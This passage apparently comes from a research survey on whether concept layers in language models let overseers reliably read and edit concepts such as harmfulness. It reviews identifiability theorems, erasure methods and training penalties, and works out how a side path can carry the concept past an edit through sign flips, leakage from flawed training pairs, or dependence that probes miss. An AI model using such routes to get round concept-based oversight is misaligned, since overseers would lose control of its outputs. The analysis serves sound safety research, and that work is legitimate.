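Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, assume that the observation is a sum of separate contributions, one from each block of hidden variables:

x = m₁(z_block 1) + m₂(z_block 2) + …

An image of two balls on a black background roughly has this structure, because each ball contributes its own pixels. The theorem recovers each block without mixing in the others, up to an invertible recoding within the block. It doesn't require labels or independent blocks. If a side path were one of the blocks, recovering it separately in this way would be close to what an overseer wants.

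Text isn't additive in this sense. In "how do I kill a Python process", the meaning of "kill" depends on the rest of the sentence. Changing the tone of a request also changes the words that express its topic, so you can't write the words for topic and tone separately and then add them together.

The last step of many concept models is additive. In Steerling-8B, for example, the output head computes logits from k̂ + û + ε. But the theorem requires the contributions to be sufficiently nonlinear, and these are linear. A linear sum stays additive after any linear mixing. If a logit is 3a + 2b and you replace a with a′ = a + b, the logit becomes 3a′ − b, which is also a sum of separate contributions. Additivity therefore gives no reason to prefer a to a′.

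### Linear concept directions

Many researchers think language models represent concepts as directions in their hidden states, so that a state is approximately a weighted sum of concept vectors. This structure can be enough to identify the concepts if only a few are active at a time.

Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, and there are three concept vectors, no two of them parallel. If exactly one concept is active at a time, all the hidden states lie on three lines, and you can read the concept vectors off the lines. If two can be active at once, the states fill the plane, and there are no longer separate lines to read the vectors from.

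Squires and Ravikumar use their framework to recover a classic theorem for the general case. The *spark* of a set of vectors is the smallest number of them that are linearly dependent. If at most s concepts are active at a time, every combination of s concepts can occur, and the spark is greater than 2s, then the data determine the individual concepts up to their order and scale. In the plane, any three vectors are dependent, so the spark is 3, which is enough for s = 1 but not for s = 2.

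This guarantee applies to individual concepts, whether labelled or unlabelled, so it would cover the side path. But an ordinary sparse autoencoder doesn't enforce the spark condition, and Squires and Ravikumar note that it lacks the guarantee, although one can check whether a trained autoencoder meets the condition.

The condition is restrictive for Steerling-8B, whose 101,196 discovered concept vectors lie in a 256-dimensional subspace. Any 257 of them are therefore linearly dependent, so the theorem can apply only if at most 128 concepts are active at a token. The theorem also doesn't allow for a residual like ε, which isn't a sparse sum of concept vectors.

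Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, try to explain why concepts would be linear in the first place. They treat concepts as discrete hidden variables that generate both the context and the next token, which suits text better than the continuous variables in nonlinear ICA. They then show that the final hidden state is approximately

h ≈ A · (log-probabilities of each concept's values, given the context) + b

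where A is an unknown matrix. The result therefore covers linear mixtures of concepts, and the mixture includes unlabelled concepts as well as labelled ones.

In a language model with a linear output head and final hidden state h, the log-ratio between the probabilities of tokens y and y₀ is h·(W_y − W_y₀), apart from any fixed offset. If h has 4,096 numbers and you can find 4,096 tokens besides y₀ whose difference vectors W_y − W_y₀ are linearly independent, you can solve for h from the output probabilities. Two models of the same size that give the same probabilities in every context must then have final hidden states that differ only by a linear map. The next token plays much the same role here as u does in nonlinear ICA. This helps in studying a side path because any part of the final state that affects the output also affects the distribution of the next token.

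Identifying concepts from hidden states requires stronger assumptions. The context has to determine the concepts almost completely, and the probabilities of the concepts have to vary little with the next token. The first assumption is reasonable for the language of a text and often for its topic. It fails for a writer's intention if people with different intentions would write the same words, as a burglar and a locked-out tenant might when asking about locks. Overseers may care most about variables like intention.

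To separate linear mixtures into single concepts, Liu and colleagues also assume that only a few concepts are active in any context. They acknowledge that several sparse solutions may fit the same hidden states equally well, and that some may capture noise instead of real concepts. They compared 12 versions of the method with sparse autoencoders on Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, using pairs of texts that differ in one concept and another task covering 113 datasets. They report better results than with sparse autoencoders, which supports using the method to find concepts but doesn't establish that the sparse solution is unique.

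Even a guarantee limited to linear mixtures would rule out some of the bypasses described earlier. The sign flip, which maps (C, R) to (C, C·R), isn't linear, and neither is the rotation by z₁, so neither can occur between the final hidden states of two such models. The shift from R to R + aC is still possible, but a penalty on covariance would remove it. If R is uncorrelated with C, the covariance between R + aC and C is a times the variance of C, which is zero only when a is zero. With such a guarantee, the covariance penalty used for Steerling-8B could in principle be enough, although it would miss the sign flip without one.

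That argument depends on a request's harmfulness, C, being uncorrelated with the legitimate content, r, that the side path should carry. Suppose instead that requests about some topics are harmful more often, so that r equals 0.5C plus independent noise. A side path with zero covariance with C then has to hold r − 0.5C, and the output half adds 0.5C back to recover r. If an overseer lowers C by 1, the model's estimate of r also falls by 0.5, so the edit changes the topic as well as the harmfulness.

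The result also applies only to the final state, which the output head receives. Earlier layers can combine concepts nonlinearly, and attention carries information about the prompt through those layers. Two models with the same final states could therefore respond differently when someone edits a concept halfway through the network, such as the safety bit in Safe Transformer.

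## What paired examples and interventions can identify

A label on S describes a single text, so it doesn't show which other properties of the text would stay the same if S changed. Pairs of texts can show this. For example, if two requests differ only in harmfulness, you can train the side path to treat them alike.

### Consistency and restrictiveness

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, worked out what several kinds of supervision guarantee for a generator, a network that turns a list of hidden numbers, called a code, into an image. Suppose one number in the code should control the size of an object, and the others its shape and colour. You might want two things from the size number:

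- Consistency: if you hold the size number fixed and redraw the rest of the code, the object's size never changes.
- Restrictiveness: if you change only the size number, nothing except the object's size changes.

Neither property implies the other, and size counts as disentangled only if both hold. The table lists the property that each kind of supervision guarantees if the generator reproduces the training distribution exactly and the true factors can always be recovered from an image.

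| Supervision for size | What the builder collects | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | images with the object's size | consistency |
| Shared-factor pairs | two images with the same size, everything else redrawn | consistency |
| Rankings | two images and which object is larger | consistency |
| Changed-factor pairs | two images that differ only in size | restrictiveness |

Labels don't guarantee restrictiveness. The counterexample uses a rotation much like the one that mixed up urgency and technicality. The generator treats two other numbers as a point in a disc and rotates that point by an angle equal to the labelled number. The images have the same distribution as before and every label is still correct, but changing the labelled number now also changes the other two factors.

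A builder can get both properties by combining labels with changed-factor pairs. Consistency for every factor would also be enough, but nobody could list every factor of a text.

In practice, consistency and restrictiveness often occur together. Shu and colleagues trained 864 models on images of coloured shapes, each with supervision aimed at only one of these properties, and found a strong correlation between the scores for the two. Since the supervision doesn't guarantee this correlation, they attribute it to the networks' inductive biases. They suspect the correlation led other researchers to believe that labels alone were sufficient.

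### Why a concept layer gets less from labels

Consistency is close to the no-effect condition. If the harmfulness unit replaces the size number and the side path replaces the rest of the code, consistency means that the side path can't change how the output treats harmfulness. Labels guarantee this for a generator but not for a concept layer.

If a generator draws the parts of its random code independently, every combination of size number and remaining code occurs in training, and the image has to match the size number each time. A concept layer instead computes both the unit and the side path from the same input, so some combinations never occur.

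A model can pass the consistency test even when the side path R is a copy of S and the output depends only on R. The test fixes one unit of the code and redraws the rest from its distribution given that unit's value. If the unit is fixed at 1, the redrawn R is always 1, so the output never changes. But if an overseer overwrites the unit with 0, R stays at 1 and the edit has no effect on the output. The test misses this because redrawing never produces that combination of values.

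A builder could close this gap by training on mismatched combinations, taking the unit from one input and the side path from another. This requires knowing the right output for each combination. If two requests differ only in S, combining the harmful request's unit with the harmless request's side path should produce the output for the harmful request. Safe Transformer's paired training covered mainly one kind of mismatch, a harmless prompt with the bit set to "unsafe".

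### Recovering what a pair has in common

Pairs can also determine what the side path contains. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, studied pairs in which some hidden variables stay the same and others may change:

x = m(q, v) and x̃ = m(q, ṽ)

Here m is the unknown mixing function, q is the part that both inputs share, and v is the part that varies. For two photographs of a horse under different lights, q would include the horse's shape and v would include the colour of the light. The variables may depend on each other, and q may influence v, but v must not influence q.

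An encoder e turns each input into n numbers between 0 and 1, where n is the number of variables in q. Training minimises

average of ‖e(x) − e(x̃)‖² − H(e(x))

The first term, alignment, is small when both members of a pair get the same code. H is the differential entropy, which is highest when the codes spread evenly over all possible values. Without the entropy term, the encoder could make the alignment term small by giving every input the same code.

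With unlimited data and the best possible encoder, the code block-identifies q. It contains everything about q and nothing else, although it may mix the variables within q. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The mixing function is smooth and has a smooth inverse.
- The hidden variables are continuous, and practically every combination of their values can occur.
- Each variable in v has some chance of changing within a pair, and it can move to any value close to its old one.
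- The builder knows n.

The proof goes as follows:

1. Some encoder achieves the best possible value of the objective. Apply Darmois's percentile construction to q alone. The resulting codes spread evenly, and they are equal within each pair because q is.
2. Any other encoder that does equally well must therefore also give equal codes within pairs and spread its codes evenly.
3. Suppose the code depended on a variable in v at some point. Because everything is smooth, the code would steadily rise or fall with that variable over a small interval. Some pairs have two different values in that interval, so their codes would differ, which contradicts step 2.
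4. The code therefore depends only on q. A smooth map from n variables to n evenly spread numbers can't merge different values of q, so the code keeps all of q.

With unlabelled data alone, Darmois's construction yields too many solutions to identify the right one. Here it is used only to prove that a solution exists, and the paired examples rule out the bad ones.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues checked the theorem on simulated data with five shared and five varying variables. The code explained at least 98% of the variance in the shared variables in every setting. It explained 7% of the variance in the varying variables when all the variables were independent and the varying ones changed in every pair, but 80% when the shared variables influenced the varying ones.

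Other results need less knowledge of the pairs. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that you can recover every variable individually if you know how many variables changed in each pair, even if you don't know which. Their theorem requires the variables to be independent. It also requires that, for each variable, there is some chance that it is the only one held constant in both of two randomly chosen pairs. If only S ever changes, every pair holds all the other variables constant, so this condition fails if there are two or more of them.

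*Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extended the block result to any number of views of the same thing, such as an X-ray, an MRI scan and a blood test from one patient. Each view may depend on only some of the hidden variables. The method recovers the block that any chosen set of views shares, and the overlap between two such blocks. It can recover the rest of a block only if the rest is independent of the overlap.

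### Swapping the roles

These theorems usually serve to recover the shared part and discard the rest as irrelevant. An overseer can use them the other way round, by making S the part that varies. The shared part is then everything except S, which is what the side path should carry. A builder would proceed like this:

1. Collect pairs of inputs that differ in S and in nothing else.
2. Train the encoder e on these pairs with the alignment and entropy terms.
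3. Use e(x) as the side path R, and remove every other route around the concept layer.
4. Train a concept unit on labels for S, and train the output half f on the unit and R.

If x and x′ differ only in S, then R(x) = R(x′), so the no-effect condition holds. The editing guarantee follows if the overseer sets the unit to the right activation.

The recipe also excludes the recodings that labels can't detect. Let S be +1 or −1, and suppose that a side path contains S·R instead of R. For two requests that differ only in S, this path contains R for one and −R for the other, so its alignment loss is 4R², compared with zero for a path that contains R. The alignment loss also penalizes the shift to R + S and the rotation by an angle of S.

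Most other ways to get a guarantee require more than this one. The builder doesn't need 20 independent directions of variation, sparse links between concepts and words, or labels for anything except S. The side path can be as nonlinear as necessary.

The alignment term alone is enough to keep the side path from responding to S. For a yes/no S, this doesn't require smoothness, because if every request has a counterpart with the opposite S and the two always get the same code, the code can't depend on S. A side path that always holds zero would also satisfy the alignment term, so the entropy term is there to make the side path keep all the other information.

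However, a side path that never responds to S can still predict it, for instance from the topic. The simulation's 80% figure shows how strong such a prediction can be. The reading guarantee therefore still needs an accurate unit.

A layer with several labelled concepts needs more than one kind of pair. Pairs that differ only in harmfulness determine a block containing everything except harmfulness, and pairs that differ only in tone determine a block containing everything except tone. The result from Yao and colleagues allows the builder to recover the overlap between these blocks, which is everything except harmfulness and tone.

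### Whether such pairs exist for text

Most of the difficulty is in the recipe's first step. Changing only one hidden variable in a finished text is hard because each edit tends to change others.

In image experiments by Von Kügelgen and colleagues, the way pairs were made strongly affected what the codes retained. The researchers used a rendering program to create scenes with seven kinds of object. When they made pairs by changing only the program's colour variables, a simple classifier identified the kind of object from the code with a score of 1.00. When they distorted the colours of the finished images instead, the score was 0.42. The distortion introduced variation that the program could not have produced, and the codes kept other regularities instead of the kind of object. Similarly, rotating a finished image changed the object's position as well as its orientation.

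Rewriting a text to change S can also change other properties. For example, someone who makes the request about the neighbour's door harmless may also change who owns the door, or lengthen the text by explaining that the writer is locked out. The encoder then learns to discard ownership or length along with S, even if the model needs them.

S can also have consequences. A person planning a burglary may ask when the owner will be out, but the theorem doesn't allow the varying part to influence the shared part. A rewriter has two options, and both have a cost:

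- If the harmless version keeps the question about the owner, the question belongs to the shared part. The side path carries it, and it remains a strong clue to S after someone edits the unit.
- If the harmless version drops the question, the question belongs to the varying part. The side path discards it, and the model can't answer such questions properly even when they are innocent.

The theorem provides no way to choose between these options. Some requests also have no counterpart. For example, it is hard to imagine a harmless request that shares every other property with a request for nerve agent instructions. In such cases the topic determines S almost completely, which conflicts with the assumption that practically every combination can occur.

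Text is also discrete. Yao and colleagues list discrete variables and finite samples as gaps between their theory and practice, and they address these gaps only through experiments.

### Spare width and flawed pairs

Nobody knows how many variables make up "everything except S" in a text. If the side path's code is too narrow, it loses some of these variables, and if it is too wide, it lets S back in. Von Kügelgen and colleagues varied the width in their simulation and found that when the code had spare numbers, those numbers encoded the varying part.

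The entropy term causes this. If a code has eleven numbers but depends smoothly on only ten variables, it fills no volume in its eleven-dimensional space, so its differential entropy is minus infinity. Letting the spare number vary with S makes the entropy finite and reduces alignment by only a limited amount.

Yao and colleagues prove a version of the theorem that doesn't require the builder to know the size of the shared block. It uses encoders that share as many variables as possible without making the main objective worse. They warn that the best solution is hard to find with limited data, and suggest tuning the size as a setting. Locatello and colleagues estimate the number of changed variables separately for each pair. They measure how much each number in the code differs between the two inputs, and treat it as shared if its difference is below the midpoint between the largest and smallest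 differences. This worked well in their image experiments but has no general guarantee.

Even with the right width, a small share of flawed pairs can let S back in. Let S be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for its harmless version, and let t be the politeness of the request, which should be the same in both. In 95% of pairs it is. In the other 5%, the rewriter also makes the harmless version more polite by 2 points. Suppose that the side path holds one number,

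R = t + βS

and that training picks β to minimise the average squared difference within pairs. The harmful version's R exceeds the harmless version's by β in a clean pair and by β − 2 in a flawed one, so the average is

0.95β² + 0.05(β − 2)²

This is smallest at β = 0.1, where it equals 0.19, compared with 0.20 at β = 0. So the best side path according to the pairs is t + 0.1S.

Even with a weight of 0.1, the side path can supply a complete copy of S. If the concept layer has an accurate unit for politeness, f can subtract that unit's value from R and multiply the result by 10 to get S exactly.

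Collecting more pairs doesn't help if the share of flawed ones stays the same. With one flawed pair in a hundred, β would be 0.02, and f could still recover S by multiplying by 50. In practice, noise in the units would limit how small a trace f could use. β would be zero if the rewriter made half of the flawed versions more polite and the other half less polite by the same amount. But errors by a single rewriter, human or machine, probably have a consistent direction, because people who turn a threatening message into a harmless one usually soften its tone.

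Rare inputs cause a different problem. If none of the pairs are in Welsh, the alignment term has no effect on Welsh requests, and the encoder could include S in their codes without increasing the loss. The theorem excludes this case by assuming pairs throughout the range of inputs. A builder could check which languages and topics the pairs cover, but could not anticipate every kind of request someone might invent after release.

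### Interventions on hidden causes

Each pair contains the same text with and without S. A less demanding kind of data consists of two collections whose texts don't have to match, an ordinary one and one in which somebody has set a hidden variable to a chosen value.

Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* that data from an intervention that sets a hidden variable can identify that variable. They assume that the observations are polynomial functions of the hidden variables and that different hidden values never give the same observation. The hidden variables may depend on each other in any way.

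Their proof first shows that any code that can reconstruct the data through a polynomial of the same degree as the one that generated it must be a linear mixture of the true variables, plus a constant. For example, suppose the observations are quadratic in a single hidden variable z, and the reconstruction is quadratic in the code ẑ. If ẑ were also quadratic in z, the reconstruction's ẑ² term would contain z⁴. The observations contain no power of z above z², so ẑ must be linear in z.

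The intervention then separates the variable from the mixture. Suppose S is a severity score and somebody has fixed it at 3 throughout the second collection. The builder requires one number in the code to be constant there. That number has the form

ẑ = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + eS + b

where z₁, z₂ and so on are the other hidden variables. S is constant in this collection but the others still vary in every direction, so ẑ can be constant only if every coefficient a is zero. This leaves ẑ = eS + b, which is S up to scale and a shift.

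An intervention that only weakens other variables' influence on S, without fixing S's value, can still give a partial result. Under a condition on the range of values S can take, the estimated variables mix with only a few others. If the mixing function isn't a polynomial, Ahuja and colleagues can identify S approximately, but they need many collections, each with S fixed at a different value.

The proof depends only on which values occur, not on how they came about, so Ahuja and colleagues also allow a builder to select ordinary data in which the variable has a single value, such as all images with the same background colour. With exact severity scores, a builder could use every text that scores 3, as long as all the other variables varied freely among those texts. The theorem doesn't cover a yes/no label, because the variable must take a continuous range of values in the full data.

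The result doesn't rule out leakage of S into a side path. Fixing S gives a number that depends only on S, but the other numbers in the code may still contain multiples of S, so the side path can hold R + aS. To prevent this, the builder would need another collection for each variable in the side path, with that variable held constant. If S is uncorrelated with everything else, a covariance penalty would also work, because only linear mixtures remain.

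Ahuja and colleagues name genomics and robotics as fields with plenty of interventional data. A biologist can switch off a gene and measure the cell, but language models learn mostly from text written without anyone experimentally setting the writers' intentions. Overwriting the bit in Safe Transformer or steering Steerling-8B intervenes on the model, not on the causes of the text, so it doesn't provide this kind of data.

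An experimenter could come closer by randomly assigning volunteers the role of a burglar or a locked-out tenant and asking them to write requests for help with a lock. The volunteers would choose what else to ask, so the consequences of S would follow naturally. But people pretending to plan a burglary may write differently from people who are planning one, and in that case the experiment would set the role rather than the intention.

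## Training the side path to hold no concept information

Builders who have labels but no matched pairs or experiments usually add a term to the training objective that penalises the side path for holding information about the labelled concepts. At best, such a penalty achieves the absence condition, I(R;C) = 0, and most penalties in use enforce something weaker. Even the full condition allows the sign flip, where an edit to the tone unit can reverse a refusal, and it lets R hold anything that nobody has labelled.

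The table starts with penalties on the contents of R, roughly from weakest to strongest. It ends with methods that limit how much the output uses R, or which examples R learns from.

| Method | What training computes | What holds if the loss reaches zero | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality penalty | dot product of the concept vector and the side path's vector | the vectors are at right angles | a complete copy of the concept |
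| Covariance penalty | covariance of each number in R with each label | R has the same average for every concept value | differences in spread or shape |
| Adversarial classifier | how well a second network predicts the label from R | that network does no better than guessing | whatever another classifier could find |
| Kernel penalty | covariance of the labels with many nonlinear functions of R | R is independent of the labels | unlabelled facts and the sign flip |
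| Mutual-information penalty | an estimate of I(R;C) | the same, if the estimate is sound | the same, plus whatever the estimate misses |
| Side-path dropout | the task loss, with R switched off at random | the concepts suffice whenever R is off | anything, whenever R is on |
| Reliance penalty | the difference between the outputs with R on and off | switching R off never changes the output | failures that appear only after an edit |
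| Gradient routing | no extra loss; some examples can't update some weights | no guarantee about R | whatever R learns from other examples |

The orthogonality penalty is the weakest because it constrains only the angle between the two vectors, and orthogonal vectors can still carry the same information. For example, suppose a variable S is either +1 or −1, the concept vector is (S, 0) and the side path's vector is (0, S). Their dot product is always zero, but S can be recovered exactly from either vector.

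### Uncorrelated but not independent

Let C be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let R be normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 when C is 0 and 3 when C is 1. Their covariance is zero because R has the same average in both cases. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, would give R a weight of zero and do no better than guessing.

But large positive or negative values of R mostly come from cases where C is 1. If you guess that C is 1 whenever |R| exceeds 1.57, you are right in 88% of the cases where C is 0 and 60% of the cases where C is 1, or about 74% overall. The mutual information is about 0.27 bits. A small neural network can easily compute |R|, so the output half of a concept model could use this information even though the covariance penalty is zero.

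A low covariance can also be an artefact of scale. If the side path divides R by 1,000 and f multiplies it by 1,000, the covariance falls by a factor of 1,000 but the model's outputs stay the same. Anyone using this kind of penalty therefore has to hold the scale of R fixed.

### What linear erasure guarantees

Erasure methods change a representation so that a concept can no longer be predicted from it. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if every number in R has zero covariance with the label. The result covers every convex loss, meaning a loss for which the loss at an average prediction is never higher than the average of the losses.

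Because a linear probe's loss is convex, replacing each R with the average R for its concept value can't raise it. If these averages are equal, the probe then makes the same prediction for every input, so a constant guess does at least as well as the original probe. Conversely, if a constant guess is the best linear prediction under cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, then no small change to the probe's weights lowers the loss. The corresponding derivatives are therefore zero, which forces the averages to be equal.

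Accuracy isn't a convex loss, so even a linear rule can beat chance in the example above. Guessing that C is 1 only when R is above 1.57 is correct about 62% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about ranking scores, which can stay informative when the averages are equal.

Belrose and colleagues also derived the smallest linear change that removes the covariance, measured by average squared distance:

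r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

μ is the average of x, W rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, P picks out the directions that covary with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Suppose the side path holds two numbers, U + C and U, where C is +1 or −1 and U is independent of C with a variance of 1. The formula turns (U + C, U) into (U, U), using the second number to subtract exactly C from the first. Setting the first number to zero would also remove the covariance, but the average squared change would be 2 instead of 1.

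For a yes/no concept, the method removes at most one direction, so it usually does little damage to a hidden state with thousands of dimensions. But it guarantees only that any weighted sum of the erased R has the same average for harmful and harmless requests. If f adds such a sum to the refusal logit, the sum could still be ±3 for harmful requests and ±1 for harmless ones, which would affect how often the model refuses.

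The guarantee also holds only for the data as a whole, not for each subset, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out. Suppose R averages +1 for harmful questions about locks and −1 for harmless ones, and the signs are reversed for questions about gardening. If the two topics are equally common and half of the questions on each are harmful, R has zero covariance with harmfulness, so the method leaves it unchanged. An output half that has topic information can still use R to determine harmfulness.

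### Penalties that detect nonlinear dependence

A kernel penalty extends the covariance penalty to many nonlinear functions of R. In the earlier example, one such function, cos(R), averages 0.61 when C is 0 and 0.01 when C is 1, so its covariance with C is not zero and the penalty would detect the difference in spread. The most common version is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. With a suitable kernel and unlimited data, it is zero only if R and C are independent.

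Sun and colleagues used linear classifiers in the adversarial training of their text generators. By the theorem on linear probes, even complete success against such classifiers would only equalise the averages of R, so a difference in spread could remain. A nonlinear classifier could detect that difference, but successful training against it would only show that this particular network, at one point in training, could not recover the concept from the side path. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, note that classifiers trained afterwards may still recover it.

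Mutual-information penalties target I(R;C) directly, but someone has to estimate it. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, trained a helper network to learn q(r | c), an approximation to the distribution of R for given concept labels. The penalty is

(average of log q(r | c) over real pairs) − (average of log q(r | c) over shuffled pairs)

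If q is exact, this penalty is never smaller than the mutual information, so a value of zero implies independence. In the earlier example, the penalty would be 1.28 bits, while the true mutual information is 0.27 bits. If the helper network instead assumed that R has the same spread for every concept value, the penalty would be exactly zero, and minimizing it would not remove the dependence.

### A guarantee for the optimum, not for the training run

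Simai and colleagues ask what a kernel penalty achieves if it works perfectly. Their design resembles a concept layer with a side path. An encoder turns a language model's hidden state X into a code Z, and a decoder reconstructs X from Z and the true concept label C. The training objective is

reconstruction error + λ · HSIC(Z, C)

They assume that C and some other content U, independent of C, together determine X, and that different combinations never give the same X. If Z is independent of C, then

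I(X;Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C)

where H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a value. With perfect reconstruction the last term is zero, so Z keeps as much information about X as any code independent of C could. No classifier, however complex, could then predict the concept from Z.

Editing needs the further assumption that no rearrangement of U's values leaves its distribution unchanged. Under this assumption, Simai and colleagues prove that replacing C in the decoder gives exactly the state that the same content would have had with the new concept value. They call the assumption mild, and for a discrete U it holds whenever all the values have different probabilities. For a continuous U it never holds, because swapping each value at percentile p with the value at percentile 1 − p leaves the distribution unchanged. If U is symmetric around zero, that swap changes its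 sign, so a code with the sign flip satisfies both ideal conditions.

The theorems describe a code with zero reconstruction error and exact independence. Simai and colleagues state that training on a finite sample might not produce such a code, so they tested how close they came.

One test tried to erase gender from BERT's states for short biographies while keeping the person's profession, which was one of 28. A five-layer network identified gender from the erased states about 56% of the time, and three other kinds of probe were 54.3% to 56.8% accurate. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.7% of the time. Another network identified the profession about 74% of the time. At a similar level of erasure, profession accuracy was only 61% with the best earlier method, even though that method used profession labels in training.

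Statistical tests found dependence that was harder to detect with probes. On tweets labelled by dialect, the team divided the held-out data into 20 separate samples and tested each for remaining dependence between code and label. Such a test gives a false alarm about once in 20 samples.

| Tweets per sample | Dependence found in the original states | Dependence found after erasure |
|---|---|---|
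| 1,000 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

An overseer who stopped at 1,000 tweets would have concluded the erasure was complete. A language model trains on billions of tokens, so its output half could learn to use a dependence that takes 5,000 examples to detect.

The team's experiment on toxicity comes closest to an overseer's problem. They took final-layer states from Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, and converted every state to its non-toxic version. New probes still classified the original prompts as toxic or non-toxic with 77.1% accuracy, compared with 86.8% before the conversion and 50% for guessing. A prompt's topic alone predicts its toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, so no method could push the probes below that level without also destroying information about the topic, which the side path is meant to carry.

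### How the penalties performed in image classifiers

Zabounidis and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of penalties on side paths. Their models were small, but the results are useful as history. One main task was to sort images into 100 classes, using 20 broader categories as concepts. Each category contains five classes, so perfect concepts alone give an accuracy of 20%. The other main task used the familiar bird photographs with a complete set of attributes. The researchers trained the output half of each model on true concept labels and added side paths of up to 64 numbers.

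They then replaced the concept estimates with either the true concepts or the estimates for another image chosen at random. The table shows classification accuracy, averaged over three training runs. Whitening is a stricter version of the covariance penalty that also removes correlations within each part of the layer.

| Model | 100 classes: own estimates | True concepts | Random concepts | Birds: own estimates | True concepts | Random concepts |
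|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side path | 11% | 20% | 1% | 75% | 99% | 2% |
| Side path, no penalty | 60% | 72% | 59% | 79% | 93% | 75% |
| Covariance penalty | 60% | 73% | 59% | 79% | 94% | 61% |
| Whitening | 60% | 68% | 59% | 79% | 96% | 60% |
| Mutual-information penalty | 60% | 83% | 8% | 76% | 96% | 19% |

Without the mutual-information penalty, random concepts reduced accuracy on the 100 classes by only one percentage point, so the side path evidently carried the broader category as well as the finer distinctions. If the side path had been independent of the category, random concepts would have reduced accuracy to 5% or less, because a random category is right one time in 20. With the penalty, random concepts reduced accuracy to slightly above 5%.

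True concepts raised accuracy even in models whose accuracy barely changed with random ones, possibly because these models use the concept units only when the side path leaves the class uncertain. On the bird dataset, whitening and the mutual-information penalty both gave 96% accuracy with true concepts, but with random concepts whitening gave 60% and the penalty gave 19%. Higher accuracy after correcting the concepts is therefore poor evidence that the side path holds no concept information.

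The covariance penalty may have missed some of the covariance between the concept units and the side path. As printed, the formula skips every pair in which the concept unit and the side-path number have the same index, so the third unit, for example, could covary freely with the third number.

The stronger penalty also lowered accuracy by three percentage points on the birds and five on knee x-rays. In a version of the bird task with noisy concept labels, the penalty forced the model to rely on concepts that were often wrong, and accuracy with true concepts was slightly lower than without any penalty.

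### Making the output rely less on the side path

A builder can also train the output to depend less on R without restricting what R contains. The simplest way is to switch off the whole side path at random during training, as Kalampalikis and colleagues do.

Dropout on the side path determines how the unit and the side path divide C between them. In the earlier example, the target is C + U, the side path is R = aC + bU and the output is Y = wĈ + R. Without dropout, any w and a that sum to 1 fit perfectly. With dropout, the unit has to predict C without help from R whenever R is off, so the best weight is w = 1. Since w + a must still equal 1 when R is on, a is zero. This holds for any dropout rate strictly between 0 and 1.

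This result depends on the unit being accurate. If the unit has the wrong sign on 10% of inputs, its best weight is 0.8 and the best side path is R = U + C − 0.8Ĉ, which again contains part of the labelled concept. Correcting a mistaken unit from −1 to +1 then raises the output by 1.6, even though the output was already right.

Dropout also depends on f being simple. Because dropout sets R to a fixed value such as zero, a flexible f can detect when the side path is off and use the concept units only then. Its training loss is as low as that of a model that always uses its concept units.

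Kalampalikis and colleagues measure how much a model relies on its concepts by calculating how much the concepts and the side path each reduce the model's loss, then reporting the concepts' share. They recommend keeping this share above 0.5 and found that a dropout rate of about 0.8 usually works well. On clothing images with an incomplete concept set, their model reached 92.4% accuracy, compared with 57.1% without a side path and 92.7% for an ordinary network. The concepts' share was 0.80. The side path seemed to work as intended, since its outputs varied for classes like "shirt", which the concepts can't identify, and were nearly constant for classes like "trouser", which they can.

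With such incomplete concepts, accuracy hardly fell even when the team switched off the side path in 99% of training steps. They rightly present this as good news for accuracy, but it also means that the remaining 1% of steps was enough for the side path to learn what the concepts lacked. If S is unlabelled and helps with the task, dropout won't keep it out of R. A share above 0.5 is no safeguard either, because the side path can still contribute almost half of the total and decide every output in a rare but dangerous category.

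Debot and Marra directly penalise the model's reliance on the side path during training. The penalty grows with the difference between the model's output probabilities with the path on and off. They switch the path off by replacing R with a value that doesn't depend on the input. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the model makes the same prediction either way.

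They tested five designs on sums of two handwritten digits and on about 200,000 celebrity photographs, with penalty weights from 0 to 5. On the sums, where the concepts are sufficient, models with a flexible f learned to avoid the side path and stayed accurate, while models with a linear f could do only one or the other. On the photographs, a linear model that predicted whether a person looked young was 84.75% accurate with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The penalty moved the largest weights from unlabelled side-path numbers to concepts such as grey hair. They also tried dropout on one design, and it raised the score less than the penalty did.

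Debot and Marra argue that independence between R and the concepts is neither sufficient nor necessary for their purpose. It isn't sufficient because R can still carry unlabelled information. To show that it isn't necessary, they describe a model whose side path chooses which logical rule to apply to the concepts. If the concepts contain everything relevant to the task, a side path independent of them has to choose rules at random, and accuracy collapses. Without a penalty for dependence, the model might give the same answer as one that applies all the rules at once, in which case its answer didn't depend on the side path.

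A penalty of zero doesn't guarantee that edits work, however. When Debot and Marra use the penalty, they let training choose the value that replaces R, partly because this takes less computation. Suppose the unit and R both equal S, and the replacement value is 0.5. If f outputs R when R is 0 or 1, and outputs the unit when R is 0.5, it makes the same prediction with the side path on and off, so the penalty is zero. But overwriting the unit while the side path is on doesn't change the prediction, because f still outputs R.

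Debot and Marra also describe a version that replaces R with values taken from other inputs. That version would penalise this f, because a unit at 1 would sometimes be paired with an R of 0, making the output wrong.

### Gradient routing

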